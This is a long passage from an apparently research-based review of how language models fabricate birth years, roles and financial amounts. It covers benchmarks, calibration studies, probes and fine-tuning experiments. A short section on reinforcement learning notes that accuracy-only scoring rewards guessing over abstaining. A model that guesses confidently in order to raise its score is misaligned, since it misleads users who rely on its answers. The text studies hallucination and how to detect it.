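In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at the Swedish university KTH, gave models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked the replies against his own knowledge. He reports testing 29 models, though his results table lists 33. Thirteen models made no errors, including GPT-5 and several Claude models. Grok 4 made nine errors, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made at least ten.

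Many of the wrong details were close to the truth. Monperrus received his doctorate from the University of Rennes 1 in 2008, but models gave the year as 2007 or 2009 and the university as Lille or Bordeaux. His postdoctoral post was at TU Darmstadt, but Gemini 3 Pro placed him at McGill. Grok 4 gave him the wrong supervisor and called him an ACM Distinguished Scientist, a title he doesn't hold. DeepSeek V3.1 credited him with a program that his former students had written without him. A reader who knew his field but not his career would find most of this believable.

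Few benchmarks have such a reliable answer key, but the ranking of models is weak evidence:

- It rests on one name, one prompt and one reply per model, so adding models says nothing about other people.
- Monperrus has no known namesakes, which rules out any test of merged identities.
- He considers himself typical of people who are not celebrities, but a professor with many publications leaves far more text behind than most people do.
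- The scores count errors without dividing by the number of claims. The longest reply was eight times as long as the shortest. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest and made the most.

Monperrus suspects that smaller models invent more details. His table does not clearly support this, since GPT-4o mini and o3-mini made no errors and Gemini 3 Pro made four. The study does show that a range of models, some recent, fabricated a career for a real and fairly well-documented person. Such errors do far more damage when a model falsely calls someone a criminal, as some people have found on asking a chatbot about themselves.

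### Why roles are harder to grade than dates

Roles are harder to grade than dates. If the answer key gives 1874, a grader can mark 1871 wrong without knowing anything about Harrowgate. But if the key lists him as honorary treasurer from 1900 to 1910 and a model calls him a governor of the infirmary, he may have been both. If the question doesn't specify a date, "treasurer" is right for one decade and wrong for the next. "Worked in the infirmary's finance office" is partly right, and "chairman" is wrong but is the same kind of role.

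Researchers deal with this by narrowing the questions or giving partial marks. Elbadry and colleagues left out gaps between holders and years in which a post changed hands. Li included 345 questions that ask for a computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. A reply earns full marks if both parts are right. The field alone earns half marks, because a model can often guess a plausible one. But a false career and "I don't know" both score zero, so the headline score doesn't measure fabrication.

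Shared or incomplete names can also make answers harder to check. In an audit of Li's questions, 59 of the 345 researchers, about one in six, shared their exact name with another researcher who had at least 100 citations. Li removed the questions about these 59. For longer texts, *Molecular Facts* (2024) adds an occupation, place or period to a claim so that a checker knows which person it concerns. In the study of local meetings, a third of the mismatches arose because the research assistant had written only a surname and the model had given a full name.

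Benchmark answer keys also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that 24% to 64% of the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks had outdated answers by July 2025, so a model could be marked wrong for naming the current holder of a role. Many benchmarks avoid the problem by excluding such questions. *Shared Doubt* (2026) filters out "who is the ceo of apple", for example, and SimpleQA accepts only questions whose answers stay the same over time. This makes the scores more reliable, but the main closed-book benchmarks therefore hardly test whether a model can name who holds a role today.

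## Sampling and internal signals: whether a model can tell that it is guessing

Benchmarks and error analyses need an answer key, which a user asking about Edwin Harrowgate does not have. It would help if a guessed birth year left a trace that a remembered one did not. Researchers have looked for such traces in models' output and in their activations, the numbers a model computes while producing each token.

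### Stated confidence and repeated answers

Wei and colleagues used SimpleQA to test the calibration of four OpenAI models from 2024: GPT-4o, o1-preview and a smaller version of each. In one test, they asked the models for a best guess and a percentage confidence. Answers given with higher confidence were right more often, but all four models consistently overstated their confidence. In the other test, they asked each question 100 times and compared how often a model gave its most common answer with how often such answers were right. For o1-preview, the two rates were roughly equal.

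SimpleQA's selection of hard questions probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The researchers also grouped replies by matching their text. If the matching did not allow for different date formats, models would look less consistent about dates than they are.

Newer models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports 123 answers that GPT-5.6-sol gave with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in them averaged 98.5%, but 21 were wrong. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same test and mildly overconfident on a harder version. Both models were working as agents, so this was not purely a test of memory.

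A broader comparison comes from ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, who put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. They used the Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.09 at 30%. Someone who picked at random among the four options and always stated 25% would average 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question.

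The Brier score also falls when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. The questions covered spatial puzzles, arithmetic, the exact wording of books, and facts that no model could have known, so the results may not apply to birth years.

In small models, stated confidence can be nearly useless for detecting errors. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Token probabilities separate their right and wrong answers much better.

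A poorly calibrated confidence score can still be useful. A model that gave 98% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one would be badly overconfident, but a program could find the errors by comparing the scores. This may be why Meyer and colleagues found stated confidence so good at ranking answers, even though other researchers find that models overstate their confidence. A user who sees only one answer and a score of 95% has no other scores to compare it with.

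### What five replies can show

Suppose a user asks a model five times for Harrowgate's birth year and gets 1868, 1871, 1874, 1879 and 1883. At most one of these can be right, and the spread suggests that the model is guessing. If the model answers 1871 all five times, the user sees no such sign of guessing, even if the correct year is 1874.

The number of plausible answers affects how informative agreement between samples is. The table shows what happens if a model picks each answer independently, with all candidates equally likely.

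| Equally likely candidates | All five replies differ | All five replies agree |
|---|---|---|
| 365 birthdays | 97% | 1 in 18 billion |
| 20 years | 58% | 1 in 160,000 |
| 5 years | 4% | 1 in 625 |
| 3 roles | never | 1 in 81 |

Repeated sampling should expose guessed birthdays much more reliably than guessed roles. Models favor some guesses over others, so they can repeat the same wrong answer. If a model gives one wrong year a probability of 70%, five sampled replies will all contain it about 17% of the time. If the software always picks the most probable token, the replies will be practically identical whether or not the model has stored the year.

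A common refinement, semantic entropy, first groups replies that mean the same thing, so that two formats of one date count together. If *p* is each group's share of the replies, the entropy can be estimated as

−Σ *p* ln *p*

This gives 1.61 for five different years and 0 for five identical ones, whether or not that year is correct. Five identical replies make a blind guess unlikely, but the model may have stored the wrong year, or it may be repeating the birth year of another Harrowgate. Guo and Li's theory of limited memory predicts such confident errors, and Meyer and colleagues found a few.

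### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model's activations might signal that a name is unfamiliar before the model writes an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Features often correspond to recognisable concepts.

The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for features that were active on a large share of one group and a small share of the other. The best features separated the two groups for all four types of entity. One was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another was active on "20 Angry Men" and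 "Wilson Brown", a non-existent player.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by changing them artificially. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smallest Gemma 2 chat model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown instead of declining. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

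The researchers had found these features in the base model, so pretraining had already produced a signal for unfamiliar names. Later training seems to have connected that signal to abstention.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They traced which features influenced one another as the model answered. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people and topics suppress it. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. For Michael Jordan, the familiar name suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport.

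A familiar name can lead a model to answer even when it lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

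The same could happen with dates. A model's training data might include a lot about Harrowgate's gift to the infirmary but not his date of birth, and the familiar name would then make the model more likely to invent one. But the evidence for this mechanism comes from a handful of prompts. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The Anthropic researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

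Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal about the particular question by comparing activations just before right and wrong answers, leaving out refusals. In the small chat model Gemma 2B, the best feature had an AUC of 0.73. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model therefore had some information about a coming error, but the signal was too weak to rely on. The feature was also active on text about undisclosed facts, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

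### Probes that check each detail in a long answer

A biography of Harrowgate might contain 30 details, four of them false, and a single score for the whole text would not show which four. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as the model writes it.

The researchers first had five open models write long answers with as many names, numbers and dates as possible. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, then marked each detail as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. Details in the last two groups counted as fabricated, so a true but obscure date could be labelled a fabrication. A human checker agreed with the labels in 84% of 50 cases. When the researchers planted errors in text from Wikipedia, the system caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

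The simplest probe takes the activations from a layer near the end of the model, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. It adds almost no computation. Only part of a false detail may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so the training method rewards the probe for giving a high score to at least one token in the detail. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's layers. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

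| Method | AUC, long answers | Fabricated details caught at a 10% false alarm rate | AUC, short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the text is to the model) | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

Every method does worse on long answers, where the probes have their largest advantage. But even the best probe would raise many false alarms. If a text contained 100 details and 20 were false, the probe would flag about 14 of the false ones and eight true ones. If only five were false, it would flag about four of them and nine or ten true ones, so most of its warnings would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues do not consider the method reliable enough for everyday use. When they used a probe to stop doubtful answers on SimpleQA, they reduced errors meaningfully but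 also lost about half of the correct answers.

The probes are weakest when a model wrongly connects things that are themselves real. If it names Harrowgate's brother as treasurer, for example, there is no invented detail to flag. The labelling system sometimes marks the whole phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reliably cover these errors. They also don't report accuracy separately for dates, numbers or roles. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results from a more complex probe, but that probe also targets names, dates and citations, so it has the same weakness.

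### Ignorance and failed retrieval

A model that lacks Harrowgate's birth year can only guess it, but a model that has stored the year may still fail to retrieve it. *HACK* separated these cases by asking each question six times. It counted the model as having the fact if all six answers were right and as lacking it if all six were wrong. On one set of trivia questions, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got about two thirds of the questions right all six times and about 30% wrong all six times, leaving few with mixed results.

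The researchers then repeated the questions that a model had always answered correctly, but changed the surrounding instructions. With natural prompts or requests to be truthful, 4% to 12% of the answers became wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be accurate.

To test the distinction, they added a vector to the activations that shifted them from the pattern typical of wrong answers towards that of right ones. The vector can't supply a missing fact. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors on facts the models had stored, but only 5% to 7% of errors on facts they seemed to lack. The gap supports the distinction, although most errors of both types remained.

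Some errors on stored facts came with high certainty, and these were more likely than others to recur when the prompt changed, so they are not just noise. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* tested filters that withhold uncertain answers and found that they let many of these errors through. This is partly true by definition, since the researchers had selected errors with high certainty, but it still matters in practice because a stricter filter would also block more correct answers. In *HACK*, probes performed better on these errors than certainty measures did, and training the probes on more such errors improved results by a few percentage points.

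*On the Tip of the Tongue* tested whether the first token of the correct answer could be read from the middle layers of small open models when retrieval failed. In a substantial fraction of failures it could, but another token scored higher at the final step. Common tokens start with an advantage, though removing it rarely restored the right answer. Transferring activations from a prompt that had worked to a differently formatted one that had failed was more effective.

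Raising the score of the correct first token to the level typical of successful answers usually made the model select that token. But most of the full answers were still wrong, so a wrong first token can't be the whole explanation.

The two causes need different detection methods. If the birth year was never in the training data, no rewording of the question can retrieve it, and the best warning signs are answers that vary across samples and an unfamiliar name. If the year was in the data but the model failed to retrieve it, the name may look familiar and the same wrong year may come up every time, but another wording might produce the right one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tests for this by counting a fact as accessible if any of the conditions tried produces a correct answer.

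For years and roles, that test is too easy to pass by luck. A model guessing evenly among five years would hit the right one at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time, compared with 3% for a model guessing a birthday evenly among 365 days. The six-answer test in *HACK* is much harder to pass by luck, but it may misclassify a stored fact as unknown if the model fails to retrieve it in all six attempts.

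### Familiarity or truth

A probe that separates right from wrong answers may be responding to how familiar the subject is. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tested this on Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model. The researchers blocked information from passing from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. If the block changed the model's probabilities more for a wrong answer than for an average correct one, they classed the error as resting on a learned association. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two often appear together. Other errors depended little on the name, such as a guess that the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

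For Llama, existing detectors achieved an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 on errors that depended little on the name, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors based on an association, sometimes no better than chance. The association-based errors looked much like correct recall internally. They made up about 16% of Llama's errors overall, but 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects.

A high overall AUC can hide this weakness. A detector with an AUC of 0.9 on 84% of errors and 0.6 on the other 16% still has an overall AUC of 0.85. A probe with that score might catch most invented birthdays of obscure people but miss the error when a model gives a famous person a relative's birth year.

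Probes probably pick up several signals, not just familiarity, and the mix may depend on the errors used to train them. The probes in *HACK* worked fairly well on errors about facts the models had stored, where lack of familiarity can't be the explanation. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes only on factual details, yet the best one also detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems, with an AUC of 0.88.

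Nearly all of these experiments used open models, because outsiders can't read the activations of closed ones such as GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe attached to one model can check text written by another, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC, so an open model could monitor a closed one. But a probe used this way works only from the finished text, so it can't detect whether the model that wrote it was guessing. It can only measure how plausible the text is according to the checking model. The probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because the smaller checking model lacked the facts needed to judge it.

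## Training experiments: whether fine-tuning increases fabrication

Fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain on unfamiliar names, as later training seems to have done for the Gemma 2 chat models, but it could also teach a model to fabricate. Suppose a training example asks for Edwin Harrowgate's birth year and gives the answer 1874. If the model stored that date during pretraining, the example only shows it how to present the fact. Otherwise, the example trains it to produce a precise year with no basis, and it might then do the same for other unfamiliar people. Several researchers had suggested this by 2023, but a proper test has to establish which facts the model had stored before fine-tuning.

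### Four grades of knownness

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, took a version of Google's PaLM 2 straight after pretraining and asked it questions built from the database Wikidata. They put each question to the model in ten prompts, each with four other questions and answers as a guide. For every prompt they recorded the most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, which makes 170 answers per question. They then graded the facts:

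| Grade | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any | Who founded Science of Mind | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any | The capital of Toledo District | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | Scott McGrew's occupation | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where Benedict is located | 36% |

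The "unknown" grade seems reliable, because even after fine-tuning the models got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right. The "weakly known" grade is less clearly reliable, because in 160 sampled answers a model can easily guess a common occupation by luck. For Scott McGrew, a journalist, the samples included "musician" as well as "journalist".

### Varying the share of new facts

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of 6,142 questions each and varied the share of facts the model didn't know from none to all. They fine-tuned the model for up to 50 passes through each set and tested it on questions about other people and places. Fine-tuning couldn't supply the answers to those questions, so a drop in accuracy meant the model was giving wrong answers about facts it could recall before.

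The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. This makes sense, because it could already produce the answers to the known examples but had to learn a new link between a name and an answer for each unknown one. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones, then fell as it learned the rest.

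The table shows results for training sets that were each made up of a single grade. The last column covers only test facts that the model could reliably recall before fine-tuning.

| Training facts | Test accuracy at the peak | After 50 passes | Highly known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
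| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After 50 training passes over facts it didn't know, the model gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions it had once reliably answered correctly. Training on facts it already half knew worked best, improving its recall of other half-known facts without harming its recall of well-known ones.

For mixed training sets, a straight line described the results fairly well:

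accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and *u* is the same for unknown examples. Accuracy is in percent. Learning unknown examples equal to a tenth of the training set therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. The formula explains 86% of the variation but is only approximate. Once the model has learned every example, the formula predicts 36.4% for a set that is half unknown, where measured accuracy was 38.8%, and 28.6% for a set that is entirely unknown, where it was 25.8%.

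Stopping early avoided most of the damage. With the half-unknown set, accuracy was 43.0% at the peak. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point, but after 50 passes the model trained without them did much better. An unknown example therefore did little harm until the model had learned it. (Changing the answers to the unknown examples to "I don't know" also prevented the later decline, though the model then declined over 40% of the test questions.)

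Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were not in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues held back seven kinds, six of which ask for a role: who owned, wrote, produced, created, performed or founded something. Accuracy on these seven fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the kinds the model had trained on, such as where a place is.

The experiment used only one model, and none of its questions asked for a date or a figure. It also trained for fifty passes, far more than most fine-tuning involves. The finding still influenced practice. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 made sure that their fine-tuning examples matched what the model had learned in pretraining.

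### Birth and death years

The most direct test on dates comes from Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They first trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open-weight model, on short biographies of 2,000 of them. For fine-tuning, they took known facts from 1,000 of these biographies and new facts from the 1,000 people the model had not seen. The test questions were about the other 1,000 people in the biographies.

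The researchers fine-tuned the model for three passes over questions about all four attributes. In the baseline, every training question was about someone who appeared in the model's earlier training data. In each variant, the questions about one attribute were instead about people who did not appear in that data.

| Attribute tested | Baseline | New facts about this attribute | New facts about another attribute |
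|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 52.1% to 53.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 61.8% to 63.5% |
| Subject | 51.9% | 24.4% | 50.8% to 51.3% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 42.6% to 44.5% |

Fine-tuning the model on the birth years of people new to it more than halved its accuracy on birth years it had already learned. It had little effect on other attributes, possibly because the training set still contained known examples of them. On real questions from Wikidata, where the training set had no such examples, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. The study counted only exact matches, so it doesn't show whether the wrong years were close to the right ones.

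Accuracy also fell on calculations based on a year. In one task, the model had to work out the tenth anniversary of a person's death by recalling the year of death and adding ten. After training on this task with unknown people, its accuracy on people it had read about fell from 67.7% to 9.1%.

Stopping early was less effective here than in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues. The model lost about half its accuracy on the affected attribute after a single pass. One likely reason is that Dang and colleagues used only new facts for one kind of question, whereas Gekhman and colleagues mixed known and unknown facts within each kind.

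A further experiment supports this. The researchers replaced between 5% and 100% of the known examples for one attribute with new ones. Accuracy fell slowly until new facts dominated, then steeply. But when the researchers also removed the remaining known examples, even a few new facts caused a severe drop. A company that fine-tuned a model on its new employees' start dates, with no other dates in the data, would be closer to this worse case.

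The larger models lost more of their accuracy on the affected attribute. Averaged over the four attributes, Qwen3 8B lost 81% and Qwen2.5 32B lost 74%, compared with about 54% for the 1.5B model. The researchers trained the larger models with different settings, so these figures don't show that size makes the problem worse.

### Replications and complications

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2024 experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 8,000 well-known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the same model trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

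They also trained the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and responses in which new facts appear only in passing. Accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0% before training to 79.5% afterwards. The final figure is also 7.4 points below the best level reached in any of their runs. The effect thus exists in ordinary instruction data but is much smaller than in a training set that is half new facts.

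New facts may not be the only cause of such losses. *Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned two models using only facts graded as "maybe known". Afterwards, Qwen2 7B's most probable answer was never right for 9% of the facts it had known well, compared with 1% for Llama 3 8B. Meanwhile, 3% of unknown facts rose to "maybe known" or better for Qwen2, and 8% did for Llama 3. Grades also shift a little when an unchanged model is retested, so not all of this movement comes from training.

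These tests all use short questions. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) looked at biographies, where the model chooses which dates and roles to include. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model on 3,468 conversations written by volunteers, then asked it for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. It declined only four times, and Wikipedia supported just 36% of the model's claims.

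The researchers then removed from the training responses any claim that the base model could not consistently recall. This removed only about 12% of the claims, but the new model declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, and 56% of the claims it made were supported. Calculated across the whole set, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, while supported claims fell by half.

This comparison changes two things, because the rewriting step also inserted refusals when too little of a response was left. An older filtering method from the same study, which helps to separate the two effects, deleted claims to which the base model gave a low probability. The resulting model declined only three biographies, yet 45% of its claims had support. Unfamiliar claims in the training data therefore seem to make a model less accurate even when its readiness to answer doesn't change. Becker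 and colleagues don't report dates, figures and roles separately.

### Overconfidence about people the model has never seen

Fine-tuning starts from a model that may already be overconfident. To see when the overconfidence begins, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a tiny model (44 million parameters) from scratch on biographies of up to 128,000 invented people (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025). Each person had a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject, an employer and a home city.

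The model learned in three stages. It first picked up the general distribution, such as which cities are common birthplaces. Its performance then stalled for a long time while it developed the mechanism for looking up a name. It learned facts about individuals only after that.

The researchers also tested the model on people who were not in the training data. For these people, the model can do no better than match the general distribution. For example, if it gives each of 365 birthdays the same probability, its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer) is ln 365, or 5.90. If it puts half its probability on one arbitrary date and spreads the rest evenly, the average loss rises to about 6.57. A loss above that of the general distribution therefore suggests unjustified confidence.

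During the long stall, the model's loss on unseen people matched that of the general distribution. The loss rose above that level soon after the model began to learn facts about individuals, so the model became overconfident about unseen people as it gained knowledge of others. It was still less confident about unseen people than about those in its training data. This puts it between the ideal calibrated model of Kalai and colleagues, which spreads its guesses evenly, and the limited-memory model of Guo and Li, whose errors can be as confident as its facts.

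Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Some of the old knowledge survived. Mixing the original biographies back into the training data helped the model recover more of what it had lost, but did not prevent the initial drop.

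Further training on people already in the model's training data did not cause this damage. In one test, some people appeared in the original data much more often than others, and the model got about half of the attributes right for the rarer ones. Fine-tuning on those rarer people raised this to nearly 70%. The damage seems to come more from new names than from further training itself. The study pools all six attributes, so it doesn't show whether birth dates are affected more than the others.

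### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning a model on new facts makes it less accurate on old ones. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to answer without a basis, which would explain why training on locations affects answers about founders. Other researchers look for damage to the stored facts or to the way the model retrieves them.

A language model's attention layers carry information from one part of a text to another, for example from a person's name to the place where the answer will appear. Its feed-forward layers process each position separately, and earlier research suggests that they store many of the facts the model has learned.

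Dang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy after training on new facts to reduced attention to the person's name at the start of the answer, which fell along with accuracy. To test whether the change in attention was a cause, they added a penalty for changes to the output of the attention layers, and this prevented much of the drop in accuracy. But on the Wikidata questions, accuracy improved under the penalty even though attention to the name fell further, so reduced attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

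Zucchet and colleagues found that attention barely changed during fine-tuning. They also reproduced the collapse in a toy network with no attention layers at all, which points to the feed-forward layers. The results of Kaplan and colleagues fit this better. They updated only some of the layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and compared what it learned with what it lost:

| Layers updated | New facts learned | Other known facts still right |
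|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

This comparison is also inconclusive. The model with only its attention layers updated learned almost none of the new facts, so it doesn't show what happens when attention layers do learn them.

Kaplan and colleagues argue that new facts interfere with similar old ones. After a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new entities had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42" for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. A general shortage of memory should have caused losses in both cases, and so should a general habit of guessing. (A model might, however, learn to guess only about things with ordinary names, which this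 test wouldn't rule out.)

The harm also depends on how closely a question's wording resembles the training data. Dang and colleagues trained models on calculation tasks about unknown people, then varied the test questions. Accuracy fell by 26% on the original tasks, by 17% on questions that looked similar but meant something different, such as whether a birth year is even instead of odd, and by only 7% on questions that meant the same but used different words. On this evidence, fine-tuning on the birth years of unfamiliar people with English names would most reduce accuracy on questions phrased the same way about people with similar names.

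### Invented amounts in financial summaries

Fine-tuning can also increase fabrication in a grounded task, where the model needs no stored facts. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned one version of Mistral 7B Instruct, a small chat model, on 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, including summaries. They trained another version on the same examples plus 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations, which they hoped would improve its handling of numbers.

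Each model then summarised 240 short texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from the annual reports that US companies file with the regulator. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, though some had percentages. The table gives the share of summaries that a program flagged for containing a currency amount absent from the text.

| Text to summarise | Number | Original model | Financial writing | Writing, concepts and calculations |
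|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts | 80 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Real, no amounts | 40 | 2.5% | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Synthetic, with amounts | 80 | 0% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| Real, with amounts | 40 | 35.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| All | 240 | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |

The overall rates come from the paper's main results. They differ from the abstract, which gives 98% for the last model, and from the breakdown by type of text, which implies about 6% for the original model. These differences don't affect the main finding.

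The original model probably fabricated amounts in fewer than 5.4% of its summaries. Nearly all of its flagged summaries came from real reports with amounts, and when Li and Liu checked them by hand, they found that the model had copied the amounts correctly but in a different format. The same problem may have inflated the fine-tuned models' rates in that row. The texts without amounts give the cleanest comparison because they contain no amount to copy. The original model added an amount to one of its 120 summaries of these texts. The version trained on financial writing did so in 97%, and the version with added calculations in 90%.

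Many of the invented amounts recurred in summaries of unrelated texts. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the summaries by the model trained on financial writing, and "USD 1011 million" in 50% of those by the model with added calculations. One text, from a report by the chipmaker Nvidia, stated that data-centre revenue had risen by 142% but gave no amounts. The summary by the model trained on financial writing gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1038 million. The model had apparently learned that a financial summary contains revenue, growth and cash flow, and it gave figures for all three whether or not the text contained them.

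Seven of the eight most common stock amounts begin with 1, which resembles the preference for small digits that Shao and colleagues found in arithmetic. But the model may have memorised the amounts from the training examples rather than made them up, and Li and Liu did not trace their source.

They conclude that training on calculations made fabrication worse. The breakdown only partly supports this, because the rise from 82.5% to 90.8% comes entirely from synthetic texts with amounts. On the 80 real texts, the rate fell from 90% to 77.5% when the training included calculations. Better arithmetic clearly did not solve the problem, but it is less certain whether it made fabrication worse.

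The researchers also tested whether the amount of training data could explain the difference. They trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing, the same number as in the mixed set, and its overall rate was 64.6%. This result does not rule out quantity as the cause, because on synthetic texts the model repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit, which left it less opportunity to invent anything.

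The study covers one 7-billion-parameter model, one set of synthetic training data and 240 short texts. It shows that as few as 1,000 examples can turn a model that rarely invents amounts into one that nearly always does, but not that training on financial text must have this effect. Training data with many summaries that contain no amounts might have taught the model to leave amounts out.

### Reinforcement learning

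All the fine-tuning in these experiments trained models to imitate given answers. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so its effect on abstention should depend on the scoring. If a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention, as on benchmarks that measure only accuracy, guessing raises the expected score, and training would gradually eliminate abstention. A penalty for wrong answers could reverse this.

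The evidence from finished models is mixed, and none of it isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini are both trained to reason before they answer, yet on SimpleQA o4-mini almost never abstained, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained about half the time. Training for reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily remove a model's tendency to abstain, although these two models differ in many other ways.

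In the biography test by Becker and colleagues, Alibaba's chat version of Qwen 3 4B declined 243 of the 500 biographies, while the version the researchers had fine-tuned on volunteers' conversations declined four. Alibaba's full post-training evidently produced a model that often declines, but the comparison doesn't show which stage was responsible. A controlled test would train copies of one model on the same questions with different scoring rules and then ask them about people who don't exist.

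### What the experiments show for dates, figures and roles

The evidence on dates is direct, but it comes from experiments with invented people. Dang and colleagues measured birth and death years separately and found that accuracy on each roughly halved when the model learned that attribute for unfamiliar people. The risk is highest when all the examples of one kind are new, and it grows as the model learns more of them. These studies don't report how the wrong years were distributed, so the errors can't be compared with the near misses and recent years found in other error analyses.

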